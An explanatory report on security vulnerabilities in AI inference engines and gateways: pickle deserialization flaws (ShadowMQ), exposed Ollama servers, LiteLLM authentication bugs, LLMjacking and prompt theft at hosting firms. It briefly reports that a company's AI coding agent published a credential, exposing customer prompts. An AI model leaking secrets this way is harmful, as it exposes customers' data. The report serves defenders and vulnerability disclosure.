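# Security vulnerabilities in AI model servers and inference engines

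## How a model server works and who attacks it

An inference engine is a program that loads a trained AI model and computes its answers to requests. vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM are engines for data-centre hardware, while llama.cpp and Ollama also run on laptops. A model server is the whole running service around a model, including the engine, a web interface, worker processes, caches and storage. Businesses with many users commonly put a gateway in front, which is a program that checks keys, routes requests to one or more model servers and counts usage.

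Attackers break into model servers much as they break into other networked software, but these servers give them access to unusual assets. A server holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run the model elsewhere. The server also handles every user's private text and has graphics processors (GPUs) that are expensive to rent.

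vLLM is a convenient example of the design. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, examined how open-source Python projects on GitHub use five serving frameworks, and found vLLM ahead in both popularity and adoption. Its developers also document their security assumptions in unusual detail. That makes its weak points easier to find in print, and is no evidence that other engines have fewer.

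### The path of a chat request

In security writing, a program trusts data when it acts on the data without checking where the data came from or what it might do. Nearly every step in handling a request involves this kind of trust.

When someone types a question into a chat application, the application sends the conversation to a gateway along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The gateway checks the key. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can then forward the request to a vLLM server in vLLM's own format, as LiteLLM's *VLLM* page describes. The gateway relies on its list of keys and the server addresses in its configuration. The server often accepts any request it receives, on the assumption that the gateway has already checked it, so an attacker who can reach the server directly avoids the key check.

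vLLM runs its web interface as a separate process, the API server, which according to vLLM's *Architecture Overview* handles the web traffic, prepares the input and streams the reply. A chat request arrives as a list of messages, but the model reads one continuous text. A chat template, a small program that ships with the model, converts the messages into that text. The server therefore runs code that the model's supplier wrote, and the client can pass parameters to it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that a client could stall vLLM by sending large requests with specially crafted values for those parameters.

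A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The tokenizer's vocabulary is another file from the model's supplier. If a message links to an image, the API server downloads it from any address the client chooses, unless the operator has restricted the permitted domains.

The API server sends the numbers to the engine core, the process that schedules the work, through a messaging library called ZeroMQ. The engine core then turns the bytes it receives back into program objects, which is called deserialization. This is safe only if the bytes cannot carry code or if no attacker can send them.

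Inside the engine core, the scheduler keeps one queue of waiting requests and another of running ones. At each step, it selects requests to advance, running ones first, and reserves memory for them, according to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which describes the code as of August 2025. Clients set some of the values the scheduler uses, such as the number of alternative answers to generate. Memory use and GPU time grow in proportion to that number, so it needs a limit. The default limit is 16,384 as of September 2026, according to vLLM's guide for operators, *Security*, which gives 64 and 128 as example limits for public servers.

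GPU workers do the computation, with one process per GPU. A worker runs the tokens through the model to get logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, then converts them to probabilities and picks one token. The first pass, called prefill, processes the whole prompt, and each later pass, called a decode step, adds one token. To avoid repeating work, the worker keeps intermediate results for every processed token in the KV cache. Workers trust the weights they loaded at start-up, as well as the compiled code and settings that earlier runs left in vLLM's cache folders. vLLM loads the contents of these folders without a cryptographic check, and some of the formats can execute code, so vLLM's developers tell operators to guard the folders as carefully as the installation itself.

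Generation stops at an end marker, a stop phrase or a length limit. The engine turns token numbers back into text, and the API server streams it to the user. The engine also parses the model's output, for example to recognise tool calls, so an attacker can send hostile input to the parser by getting the model to write it.

Other engines have a similar layout. Mini-SGLang, a compact version of SGLang, passes each request from the API server to the tokenizer, scheduler and engine, then returns the output through a detokenizer. It also uses ZeroMQ for control messages. Because the designs are so similar, a mistake found in one project is worth looking for in the others.

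### Sharing and splitting the work

To produce a single token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. Doing this for one user at a time would waste most of the hardware's capacity, so engines process several users' requests together in a batch. In vLLM, as Gordic explains, the worker joins all the sequences in a batch into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to restrict each request to its own tokens. Keeping users' requests separate within a batch therefore depends on the software setting these positions and masks correctly.

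Prefix caching saves work across requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each complete block a fingerprint

h(i) = H( h(i−1), tokens in block i, extra data )

where H is a hash function, which condenses its input into a short number. Because each fingerprint includes the one before it, two blocks match only if everything before them matches as well. When a new prompt's fingerprints are already in the store, the engine reuses the KV cache for those blocks and the answer starts sooner. The feature is on by default. The extra data can include a salt, a secret value that confines reuse to requests carrying the same salt.

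A large model may not fit in one GPU's memory. A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU has 80. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy; at four bits, the same model would need roughly 200 gigabytes. Operators can also split the model across GPUs. In an example from vLLM's developers, 16 GPUs each load about 50 gigabytes. Servers commonly hold eight such GPUs, so this model would span two machines, and its intermediate results would cross the network at every step. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines, which requires sending the KV cache from one to the other.

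vLLM's developers describe all traffic between the machines in a deployment as insecure by default. Much of this traffic runs on the distributed features of PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM is built on. These features send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for speed and intended the features only for private networks, so operators depend on their own firewall for protection.

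### Five attackers

What an attacker can do depends first on what they can reach.

A client of the API can send requests and read answers. Clients include paying customers, thieves with a stolen key and, on an open server, anyone. They control the prompt, any images or links, the sampling settings and sometimes the template parameters. This access is limited, but no operator can remove it without closing the service. A serious enough bug lets a client do much more. For example, a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server led from ordinary requests to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on the machine.

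Someone on the internal network, perhaps using a compromised machine in the same data centre or a neighbouring container, can reach parts of the server that clients never see. Their likely targets are the engine's internal sockets, including those affected by ShadowMQ, a family of flaws that spread as developers copied unsafe messaging code between engines. These internal channels can also be reachable from more machines than the operator thinks. *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a vLLM channel for moving KV cache. Operators could assign the channel to a private address, but PyTorch ignored the setting and listened on every network interface.

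Developers do not always fix flaws that attackers can exploit only from this position. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes remote code execution in vLLM's older V0 engine when it splits a model across several hosts. The maintainers judged the fix invasive and the configuration rare, and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, so they left the flaw in place and advised using a secure network.

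An attacker who publishes a model file may never connect to the server, because the victim downloads and loads the file. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used model library, where a crafted file could run arbitrary code during loading. A supplier can also change the model's behaviour through its weights or template, without attacking the server.

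An attacker can also be a customer with an ordinary account who targets other customers on the same hardware. Batching and prefix caching make users share memory and computing time, so a patient customer may infer from response times what somebody else has asked, without breaking into the server.

The most powerful attacker is one who controls the host machine, such as a cloud provider's administrator or an intruder with administrator rights. This attacker can read the weights and prompts, which normally sit unencrypted in memory while the engine computes. Credentials are also exposed when vLLM spreads work over several machines with Ray, a framework for distributed programs, because it can copy almost all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, including access tokens and cloud storage keys. vLLM treats every machine in the Ray cluster as trusted, so renting even one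 worker from a party you distrust breaks that assumption. The main technical defense against an attacker who controls the host is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading its memory.

An attacker can move from one position to another. A client who gains code execution through a request then has the access of someone on the internal network, and with administrator rights can read memory as the host operator can. A flaw in an obscure internal channel can therefore matter to a company that exposes only its public API.

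### Three harms

An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights from disk or memory, which gives them a complete copy. An attacker with only a client's access can instead collect a large number of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them.

Manipulation means that an attacker makes the server give users answers the operator did not intend. The attacker may replace the model's weights, alter the chat template or corrupt data the engine has stored. The server need not crash, so monitoring software that checks only whether it responds can miss the attack.

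Unauthorised access to computing power or data is the broadest of the harms. It includes running workloads on someone else's GPUs, reading other users' conversations and stealing the credentials a server holds for other systems. This category also covers attacks that only crash or stall a server, because they deprive authorised users of computing power.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

The public learns about these flaws largely from advisories. At vLLM, researchers report flaws privately through GitHub. A team described in vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* assesses each report, drafts an advisory if the flaw is confirmed, and coordinates the advisory's release with the fix. The flaw usually receives a CVE number, which is a public identifier, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are labeled "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are labeled "critical".

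The score follows from a short list of judgements. In version 3.1 these include whether an attacker can come in over a network, whether they need an account, and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a flaw with the worst value on each of these and no effect beyond the vulnerable component, the formula gives

- impact: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87
- exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

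The sum is 9.76, which the rules round up to 9.8. No term in this base score describes a particular company's server. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published by FIRST, which maintains CVSS, describes the base score as a worst case not tied to any particular system, and says users should add facts about threats and their own environment. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk".

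A high severity score doesn't mean that a given server is affected. One example is CVE-2025-32444, a vLLM flaw from April 2025. vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV cache between machines, deserialized messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code during unpacking. The integration's sockets listened on all network interfaces. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 10.0, the maximum, in *CVE-2025-32444* (2025). But the flaw affects only vLLM servers that use the Mooncake integration, and NVD's *CVE-2025-32444 Detail* limits it to versions from 0.6.5 up to the fix in 0.8.5. An operator who prioritized fixes by score alone would put this flaw first even if their server didn't have it.

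Scorers also differ. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives the same flaw 9.8, using the same values as the calculation above. Those values are already the worst possible, so the higher score must reflect a different view of "scope", which is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

A CVSS score accounts for a firewall only if the user adjusts the score for it. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 allows the user to change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent network" when a system sits exclusively behind a firewall. This lowers the attack-vector value from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score from 9.8 to 8.8. The drop is small for a socket the public can no longer reach, and the attack-vector scale has no setting for a socket that no attacker can reach. An inventory of open ports is therefore more useful than the score for judging whether outsiders can get in.

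Low scores can also mislead, by understating the risk. vLLM's security policy lists side-channel attacks, which extract information from signals such as timing, among the issues that often score below 4.0. Such a leak may be harmless on a server with one user, but it could be the most serious flaw on a server shared by competing companies.

Operators can no longer expect a US agency to check each severity score. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, used to analyse every CVE. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes its practice of assuming the worst when a vendor withholds details, so a flaw with no details at all scores 10.0. CVE submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would analyse only CVEs that met certain priority criteria and would stop routinely adding its own score when the submitter had supplied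 one. For many flaws in AI software, the published score may now come from the submitter alone.

### What kinds of flaw turn up

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count of such advisories in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched GitHub's advisory database from January 2025 to January 2026, using keywords such as "llm", "ollama" and "vllm", and found 295 advisories about 133 software packages. Because keyword searches also return unrelated packages, they read each package's documentation and classified 84 packages as LLM software (226 advisories), 16 as general tools common in LLM systems (34 advisories), and 33 as unrelated (35 advisories) by hand.

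Each advisory normally carries one or more labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. These were the ten most common labels across all 295 advisories.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Input becomes part of code that the program runs | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Untrusted bytes become program objects | 22 |
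| Command injection (CWE-77) | Input changes a command | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | Input changes a command to the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Input runs as a script in a user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient pattern matching (CWE-1333) | Crafted text makes a search run far too long | 14 |
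| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | A request can claim unlimited resources | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | A request can exhaust the machine | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Input changes a database query | 11 |

All of these weaknesses are older than large language models, and Shifat and colleagues report finding no new class of coding weakness specific to LLM systems. This conclusion is plausible, but the method somewhat favours it, because advisory writers choose CWE labels from an existing catalogue and would probably give a truly new kind of mistake the nearest old label. The sample also includes agent frameworks and chat applications as well as model servers, and some of the cross-site scripting will come from web pages that a bare engine does not have. The ranking therefore covers the whole field, and the proportions for engines alone may well differ.

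Two of the researchers independently annotated a random sample of 100 of the 260 relevant advisories, using risk categories from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76). Supply-chain risk applied to 44 advisories, excessive permissions for the model to 20, and prompt injection, in which crafted text redirects a model, to 18. More than a third of the sample fell into several categories. An attacker can therefore reach a conventional command injection flaw by a new route, through a prompt and the model's output, which the CWE label does not record.

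Ma and colleagues measured how often attacks need that route. Five researchers manually reviewed 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components. Only 116 involved language models, and in 41 of those the attack depended on something the model did. Slightly over half of the 41 were critical, a larger share than in any of the comparison groups. The other 75 language-model records had a mix of weaknesses similar to that of conventional flaws.

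Defenders can apply most of what they know from other software. About four in five of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected already had a fix at the time. Missing authentication was more prominent among the 100 advisories they annotated than in the full set. Where authentication is missing, an attacker can use the service without proving their identity.

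## Open ports, weak logins and stolen keys

Ollama is the clearest example of a server without a login. It ships with no authentication on its functions for uploading, creating and publishing models, according to Borecraft's guide for operators. Ollama is meant for people who run a model on their own laptop and connect to it from another program on the same machine, so a password would only get in the way. Engines built for data centres tend to leave the login optional because their operators rely on the gateway to check keys.

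Both reasons hold only while strangers cannot reach the server. A program that accepts connections listens on one or more of its machine's network addresses. Ollama listens by default on localhost, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, as OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* explains. Changing one setting makes it listen on every network interface. Someone might do this to use a desktop computer's GPU from a laptop in another room. A home router or cloud firewall may still block connections from outside. If neither does, anyone on the internet can connect without a key.

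Ollama's documented functions let any stranger who connects run prompts, list the installed models, load them into memory, download new ones, and copy or delete existing ones. Running prompts uses the owner's GPU time, and the list of models may reveal what a company is working on. Deleting a model breaks every application that relies on it. If the stranger then creates a different model under the old name, those applications will receive its answers instead. The stranger might also be able to copy a company's private model with the publishing function, which uploads models to an outside registry. Installing patches doesn't prevent any of this, because the software is working as documented.

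### How many servers are open

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, ran the broadest published scan with the internet-scanning company Censys. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes their effort to map the Ollama servers reachable from the public internet, including where they are and which models they run. They found about 175,000 in 130 countries. Nearly a third were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.

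Other counts vary widely. In September 2025, Cisco Talos found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. In April 2026, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* ran the same query and found over 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the European Union. It attributes part of the 22-fold rise to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. The security company Cyera put the number at more than 300,000 when it disclosed Bleeding Llama, a flaw that leaks data from an Ollama server's memory, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

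Some of the servers in such counts are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable software and record attacks. Censys' *Ollama Drama* tries to filter these out by excluding every host with more than 45 services. Over 70 percent of the apparent Ollama hosts in one large Amazon network ran 49 or more services each, unusually many for a real machine, while no host at the German company Hetzner had more than 26. The filter left about 10,600 exposed Ollama services in data from around September 2025. The cut-off is a rule of thumb and will miss honeypots that imitate only Ollama.

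The 175,000 figure is the best available measure of the problem's scale, but it counts addresses that responded as an Ollama server would. It could include decoys, and it could count one server twice if its address changed. A cautious estimate is at least ten thousand real open servers, and perhaps more than a hundred thousand. A scan also can't show who owns a server, whether it holds anything valuable or whether anyone has abused it, and it misses servers reachable only from inside a company's network. These counts cover Ollama alone, so we can infer little from them about vLLM, SGLang or Triton.

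About 48 percent of the hosts in the SentinelOne and Censys scan advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as running code or fetching data. The danger depends on what else the owner has connected, though SC Media's report treats tool calling as a sign of greater danger. With Ollama, the model only writes a request to use a tool, and the client's program controls whether the tool runs. Sending prompts to such a server therefore doesn't automatically let a stranger run commands on it.

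### LiteLLM and the risks of a gateway

A weak login matters more on a gateway, because one gateway can hold a company's keys for every AI provider it uses and receive every prompt its staff send. The LiteLLM gateway is present in about a third of the cloud environments that the cloud security company Wiz has data on. In *Off Guard*, a study for Wiz, Cohen and Shriki (2026) scanned 3,074 LiteLLM instances on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6 percent) either accepted the default master key, which gives administrator access, or required no key. If operators had set up no authentication, LiteLLM made every visitor an administrator.

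The two researchers then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM's source code for ways to turn this access into control of the machine. They found two useful administrator functions. The first lets administrators write Python code for guardrails, the checks that a gateway runs on prompts and answers. The server ran that code with full rights over its operating system, so an attacker with the default key could run any code on the machine. LiteLLM's developers have patched this flaw, CVE-2026-59821, and the rule that made everyone an administrator.

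The other function lets an administrator create a pass-through route, which forwards requests from the gateway to another address. LiteLLM doesn't check the address. Machines in a cloud commonly get temporary credentials from an internal service that outsiders can't reach. An attacker can route a request to that service through the gateway, obtain the gateway's credentials, and use them elsewhere in the company's cloud account. What they can do there depends on the permissions the company gave the machine.

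LiteLLM still allows this, and Cohen and Shriki say it doesn't count as a vulnerability. Their view has some merit, since the function is meant to forward requests and administrators are supposed to be trustworthy. But it depends on a secure login, and anyone on the internet could become an administrator on the instances that accepted a default key or no key at all.

A third problem affected operators who had chosen a strong key. LiteLLM supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and uses a separate login check for it. The check has to accept both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens from outside services such as GitHub. When a token failed as a LiteLLM key, the code treated it as a token for an outside service and let the request through with an empty identity. It never verified the token, so any arbitrary token could open a session.

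This flaw, CVE-2026-59822, gave the attacker access to any tools that the operator had opened to all keys, but not administrator rights. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for uses such as internal knowledge bases and calendars, which an operator might reasonably consider low-risk if only colleagues could reach them. Cohen and Shriki confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of public instances. This shows that it was common, but not how many of those instances had sensitive tools behind them. They also saw attackers exploiting it against Wiz's honeypots, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. A patch is available.

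Wiz's 9.6 percent applies to gateways on the public internet, whose operators may be less careful than average. Gateways on private networks may have better or worse keys, but a scan from outside can't check them. These private gateways also face attackers who already have an account. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports two flaws that such attackers could use, which Check Point researchers described in October 2026. In CVE-2026-35029, LiteLLM failed to check whether a user had permission to change its configuration, which could lead to code execution. In CVE-2026-59823, a user could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so expose the company's provider keys. Any account was enough to take over the gateway, however strong its password. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9.

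### Reselling stolen access

A stolen key to a leading AI model is easy to sell, because the buyer can use it from anywhere and the bill goes to the key's owner. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term "LLMjacking" for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through stolen credentials or exposed servers. The name echoes cryptojacking, in which attackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers published the first documented cases of LLMjacking in mid-2024.

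The most detailed recent account is *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It draws on Mandiant's investigations at finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

Attackers found some credentials in public GitHub repositories, where developers had published them by mistake, and stole others by taking over logged-in sessions. Besides model keys, their targets included cloud identity credentials, service account keys and GitHub access tokens, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). With one of these, an attacker can search the victim's cloud account for more credentials, raise their own permissions and switch on AI services. In several incidents the victim had never activated those services,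 so a company can suffer LLMjacking without using AI. The attackers may also exploit flaws in gateway software, and Google expects more of this.

Some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers". These criminal gateways pool stolen keys from many victims and sell access through a single address, much as a legitimate gateway combines several providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single company with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, the seller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn what the victim lost. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) identifies a service called Jet Night that has an unlimited plan at about the same price. Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

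In some incidents, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total before the victim cut off access. One attacker made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. Another created and deleted short-lived service accounts to avoid controls, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Mandiant was called in to investigate these cases, so they are probably much worse than a typical theft, and they can't be used to estimate how many companies have been affected.

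Some attackers use the same access to generate AI activity just to increase the victim's bill. CrowdStrike, another security company, calls this "cost harvesting" (Business Standard, 2026). The distinction matters for detection because these attackers have no reason to keep usage low, unlike resellers, who benefit from keeping the key working.

### Prompt theft at three hosting firms

Credentials also leak through prompts. A developer who asks a model to fix a program may paste in a file containing a password, and the password then passes through every company that handles the request. One such company is OpenRouter, a public gateway that forwards customers' requests to many inference providers, which run the models.

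From July to November 2026, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services to test what happens to secrets contained in prompts. Each prompt included web links and credentials called canary tokens, including working Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys for empty accounts. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have obtained it from that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them.

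The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which someone stole every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The thief obtained a couple of hundred AWS keys and tested some within hours. They searched storage and password stores, and tried to add users and create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Trying to create Bedrock keys resembles the start of an LLMjacking attack, but the accounts were empty and the thief's purpose is uncertain.

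Dragos observed the use of its planted secrets directly. Several of its other conclusions are inferences of varying strength:

- **Real customers' prompts.** The providers processed the bait alongside ordinary requests, so the attackers "almost certainly" copied those as well, as Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports. This is a strong inference, since a thief would have had little means of separating the bait from the rest, but the number of customers is unknown.
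- **The point of theft.** Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. This suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, rather than from the inference engine.
- **One attacker at two firms.** Someone used secrets from two of the providers from the same rented server. A single attacker is the simplest explanation, though two groups could have shared the machine or the stolen data.

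On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) attributes the removals to the results of its own investigations, and says that these showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is not known whether the three providers are the three firms that Dragos found breached, because Dragos had not named those firms and OpenRouter had not named the ones it removed as of 1 December, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos also reported providers that appeared to be ignoring customers' privacy settings without any break-in, which could be another reason for removal.

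The hosting company Together AI disclosed on 21 November that an AI coding agent had published one of its credentials in a public company GitHub repository (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). The credential gave access to a private store of customer prompts that Together had collected for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July. An outsider downloaded the prompts, including five of the researchers' decoys, and then tested secrets found in them (TrustList, *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*). The dates are consistent with the earliest breach Dragos found, but that is not enough to identify the firm involved. Fireworks AI, another hosting company, disclosed a separate breach in November that exposed some chats from the note-taking service Notion (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion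 AI Chat Transcripts*).

Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenRouter withdrew this status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model), in some cases because the researchers had raised concerns about the provider and in others as a precaution. Even a provider that honours the flag has to receive the prompt to answer it, and an intruder can copy the prompt at that point.

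Other leaks came from companies and sellers that customers may not have known were involved. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected the prompts. One seller, apparently an individual using home broadband in France, manually tried passwords found in two prompts. Another gateway had been forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. It has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

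Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems had opened links from more than half the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Opening a link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. The Chinese AI company MiniMax responded publicly to OpenRouter's report on 24 November, according to anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026, in Chinese). MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically visited some of them. It has switched this off on the forwarding routes it confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders apart from the link visits.

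That account could explain many automatic visits, but not everything Dragos recorded. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat service, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so it inferred that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

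### Controls and their limits

The most effective protection for an engine is to keep it off the public internet by leaving it on localhost or a private network, with a gateway as the only way in. This would remove a server from every count above. It doesn't stop an intruder who is already on the private network, and it concentrates the risk in the gateway, which therefore needs a unique master key, prompt updates and its own firewall rules. Check Point also advises operators to log in as a user with a limited role and confirm that the limits work. Blocking the gateway from the cloud's internal credential service, or giving its machine very few permissions, would reduce the damage if an attacker became an administrator.

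A scoped key works only for certain models or amounts of use, so a thief gains less by stealing it. Google and Mandiant recommend scoping keys, scanning code repositories for published secrets, and using phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for cloud accounts. Multifactor authentication protects a person's login but usually not an API key, because a program must be able to use the key unattended. Scoped keys fail if the gateway enforces their limits badly, as in the Check Point flaws, or if an attacker steals the broad provider keys that the gateway stores.

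Spending caps limit the cost of LLMjacking, and a company that receives only a monthly invoice may especially need them. They work best across a whole account, since an attacker can create new service accounts to avoid limits on individual ones. However, a thief who uses up a hard cap also shuts out the company's own users. Google and Mandiant advise treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident, which could catch an attacker before the bill grows. None of these measures detects someone who only copies prompts, because the customer pays for those requests anyway.

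Customers have fewer options against prompt theft. They can restrict OpenRouter to endpoints with zero retention, but the setting binds only the provider that receives the request, not an intruder or an undisclosed reseller. Leaving passwords and private links out of prompts is more dependable, if developers remember to do it. Dragos suggests that customers plant canary tokens in their own prompts. These are decoy secrets that can trigger an alert when someone uses them, but they won't detect a thief who only reads the prompts or never tries the token.

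A team that runs a model on its own hardware needs no outside provider. The cheapest complete machine in Dragos's examples, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, costs $6,950. Dragos considers running models this way worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The team is also responsible for closing the ports and adding a login, which the owners of thousands of Ollama servers have not done.

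## Messages that run as code when the server unpacks them

Closing public ports and adding a login protects an engine's web interface, but the engine's processes also exchange messages over internal sockets, which often have no login. In several engines, an attacker could run any code on the machine by sending one message to such a socket, because the receiving process unpacked the message with Python's pickle format.

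### How unpacking a pickle runs code

JSON and similar formats store text, numbers and lists. A pickle also stores instructions for rebuilding the original Python objects, and the receiving program carries these out as it reads, as CERT/CC, a US-sponsored centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) describes the mechanism, which has four steps:

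1. The sending program calls a method on the object. The method returns a function and some arguments, which together will recreate the object.
2. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the message.
3. The receiving program reads the message, looks up the function and calls it with those arguments.
4. The result becomes the rebuilt object, which the program can now inspect and use.

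An attacker can write a message that names some other function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and the receiving program will call it while unpacking. Checking the type of the unpacked object doesn't prevent this, because the command has already run by then. Pickle is designed to work this way, and Python's documentation warns against unpickling untrusted data. Model files saved as pickles carry the same risk.

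Engines used pickle anyway because it saves work. An engine's processes constantly pass each other requests, settings and results. Pickle can pack most of these objects as they are, so developers don't have to define a format for each kind of message. ZeroMQ's Python library also has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it in one call.

This is fairly safe while all the processes belong to one program on one machine and nobody else can send them messages. Once an engine spans several machines, the same messages travel over a network. ZeroMQ makes this change easy for developers because the same calls work with a network address and the code that unpacks the messages doesn't have to change.

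### ShadowMQ

In 2024, the security company Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. The framework used recv_pyobj, which unpacks messages with Python's pickle, on network sockets that had no authentication, so anyone who could connect could run code on the server. Meta patched the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, that October by replacing pickle with JSON.

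The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft. They named the pattern ShadowMQ. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

Oligo blames copying for the whole chain of flaws. It has good evidence of copying among vLLM, SGLang and Max Server, but it doesn't identify a copied file behind the TensorRT-LLM flaw or show that vLLM's code came from Meta. The TensorRT-LLM and vLLM developers may have independently used the same convenient function. If so, searching for copied files would miss some cases, and searching for the function itself would be more useful.

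AMD's AITER, a library of GPU routines for AI, probably also contains copied code. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes how versions up to 0.1.14 unpickle data without authentication in a file called shm_broadcast.py. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) links vLLM's flaw to a file with the same name, and both projects used the same pair of ZeroMQ socket types.

Malicious messages can also come from a trusted machine. When vLLM's older V0 engine ran across several machines, the secondary ones connected to the primary and unpickled whatever it sent them. An attacker who had taken over the primary could therefore take over the rest, as Debian's *CVE-2025-30165* explains.

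Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. Much other software uses ZeroMQ, and a socket that responds doesn't necessarily unpickle what it receives. The scan therefore shows that operators expose these sockets, but not how many an attacker could exploit.

The projects responded in different ways.

| Project | Identifier | Repair | Status |
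|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | New V1 engine as the default | Maintainers declined to fix V0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Authentication code on messages | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
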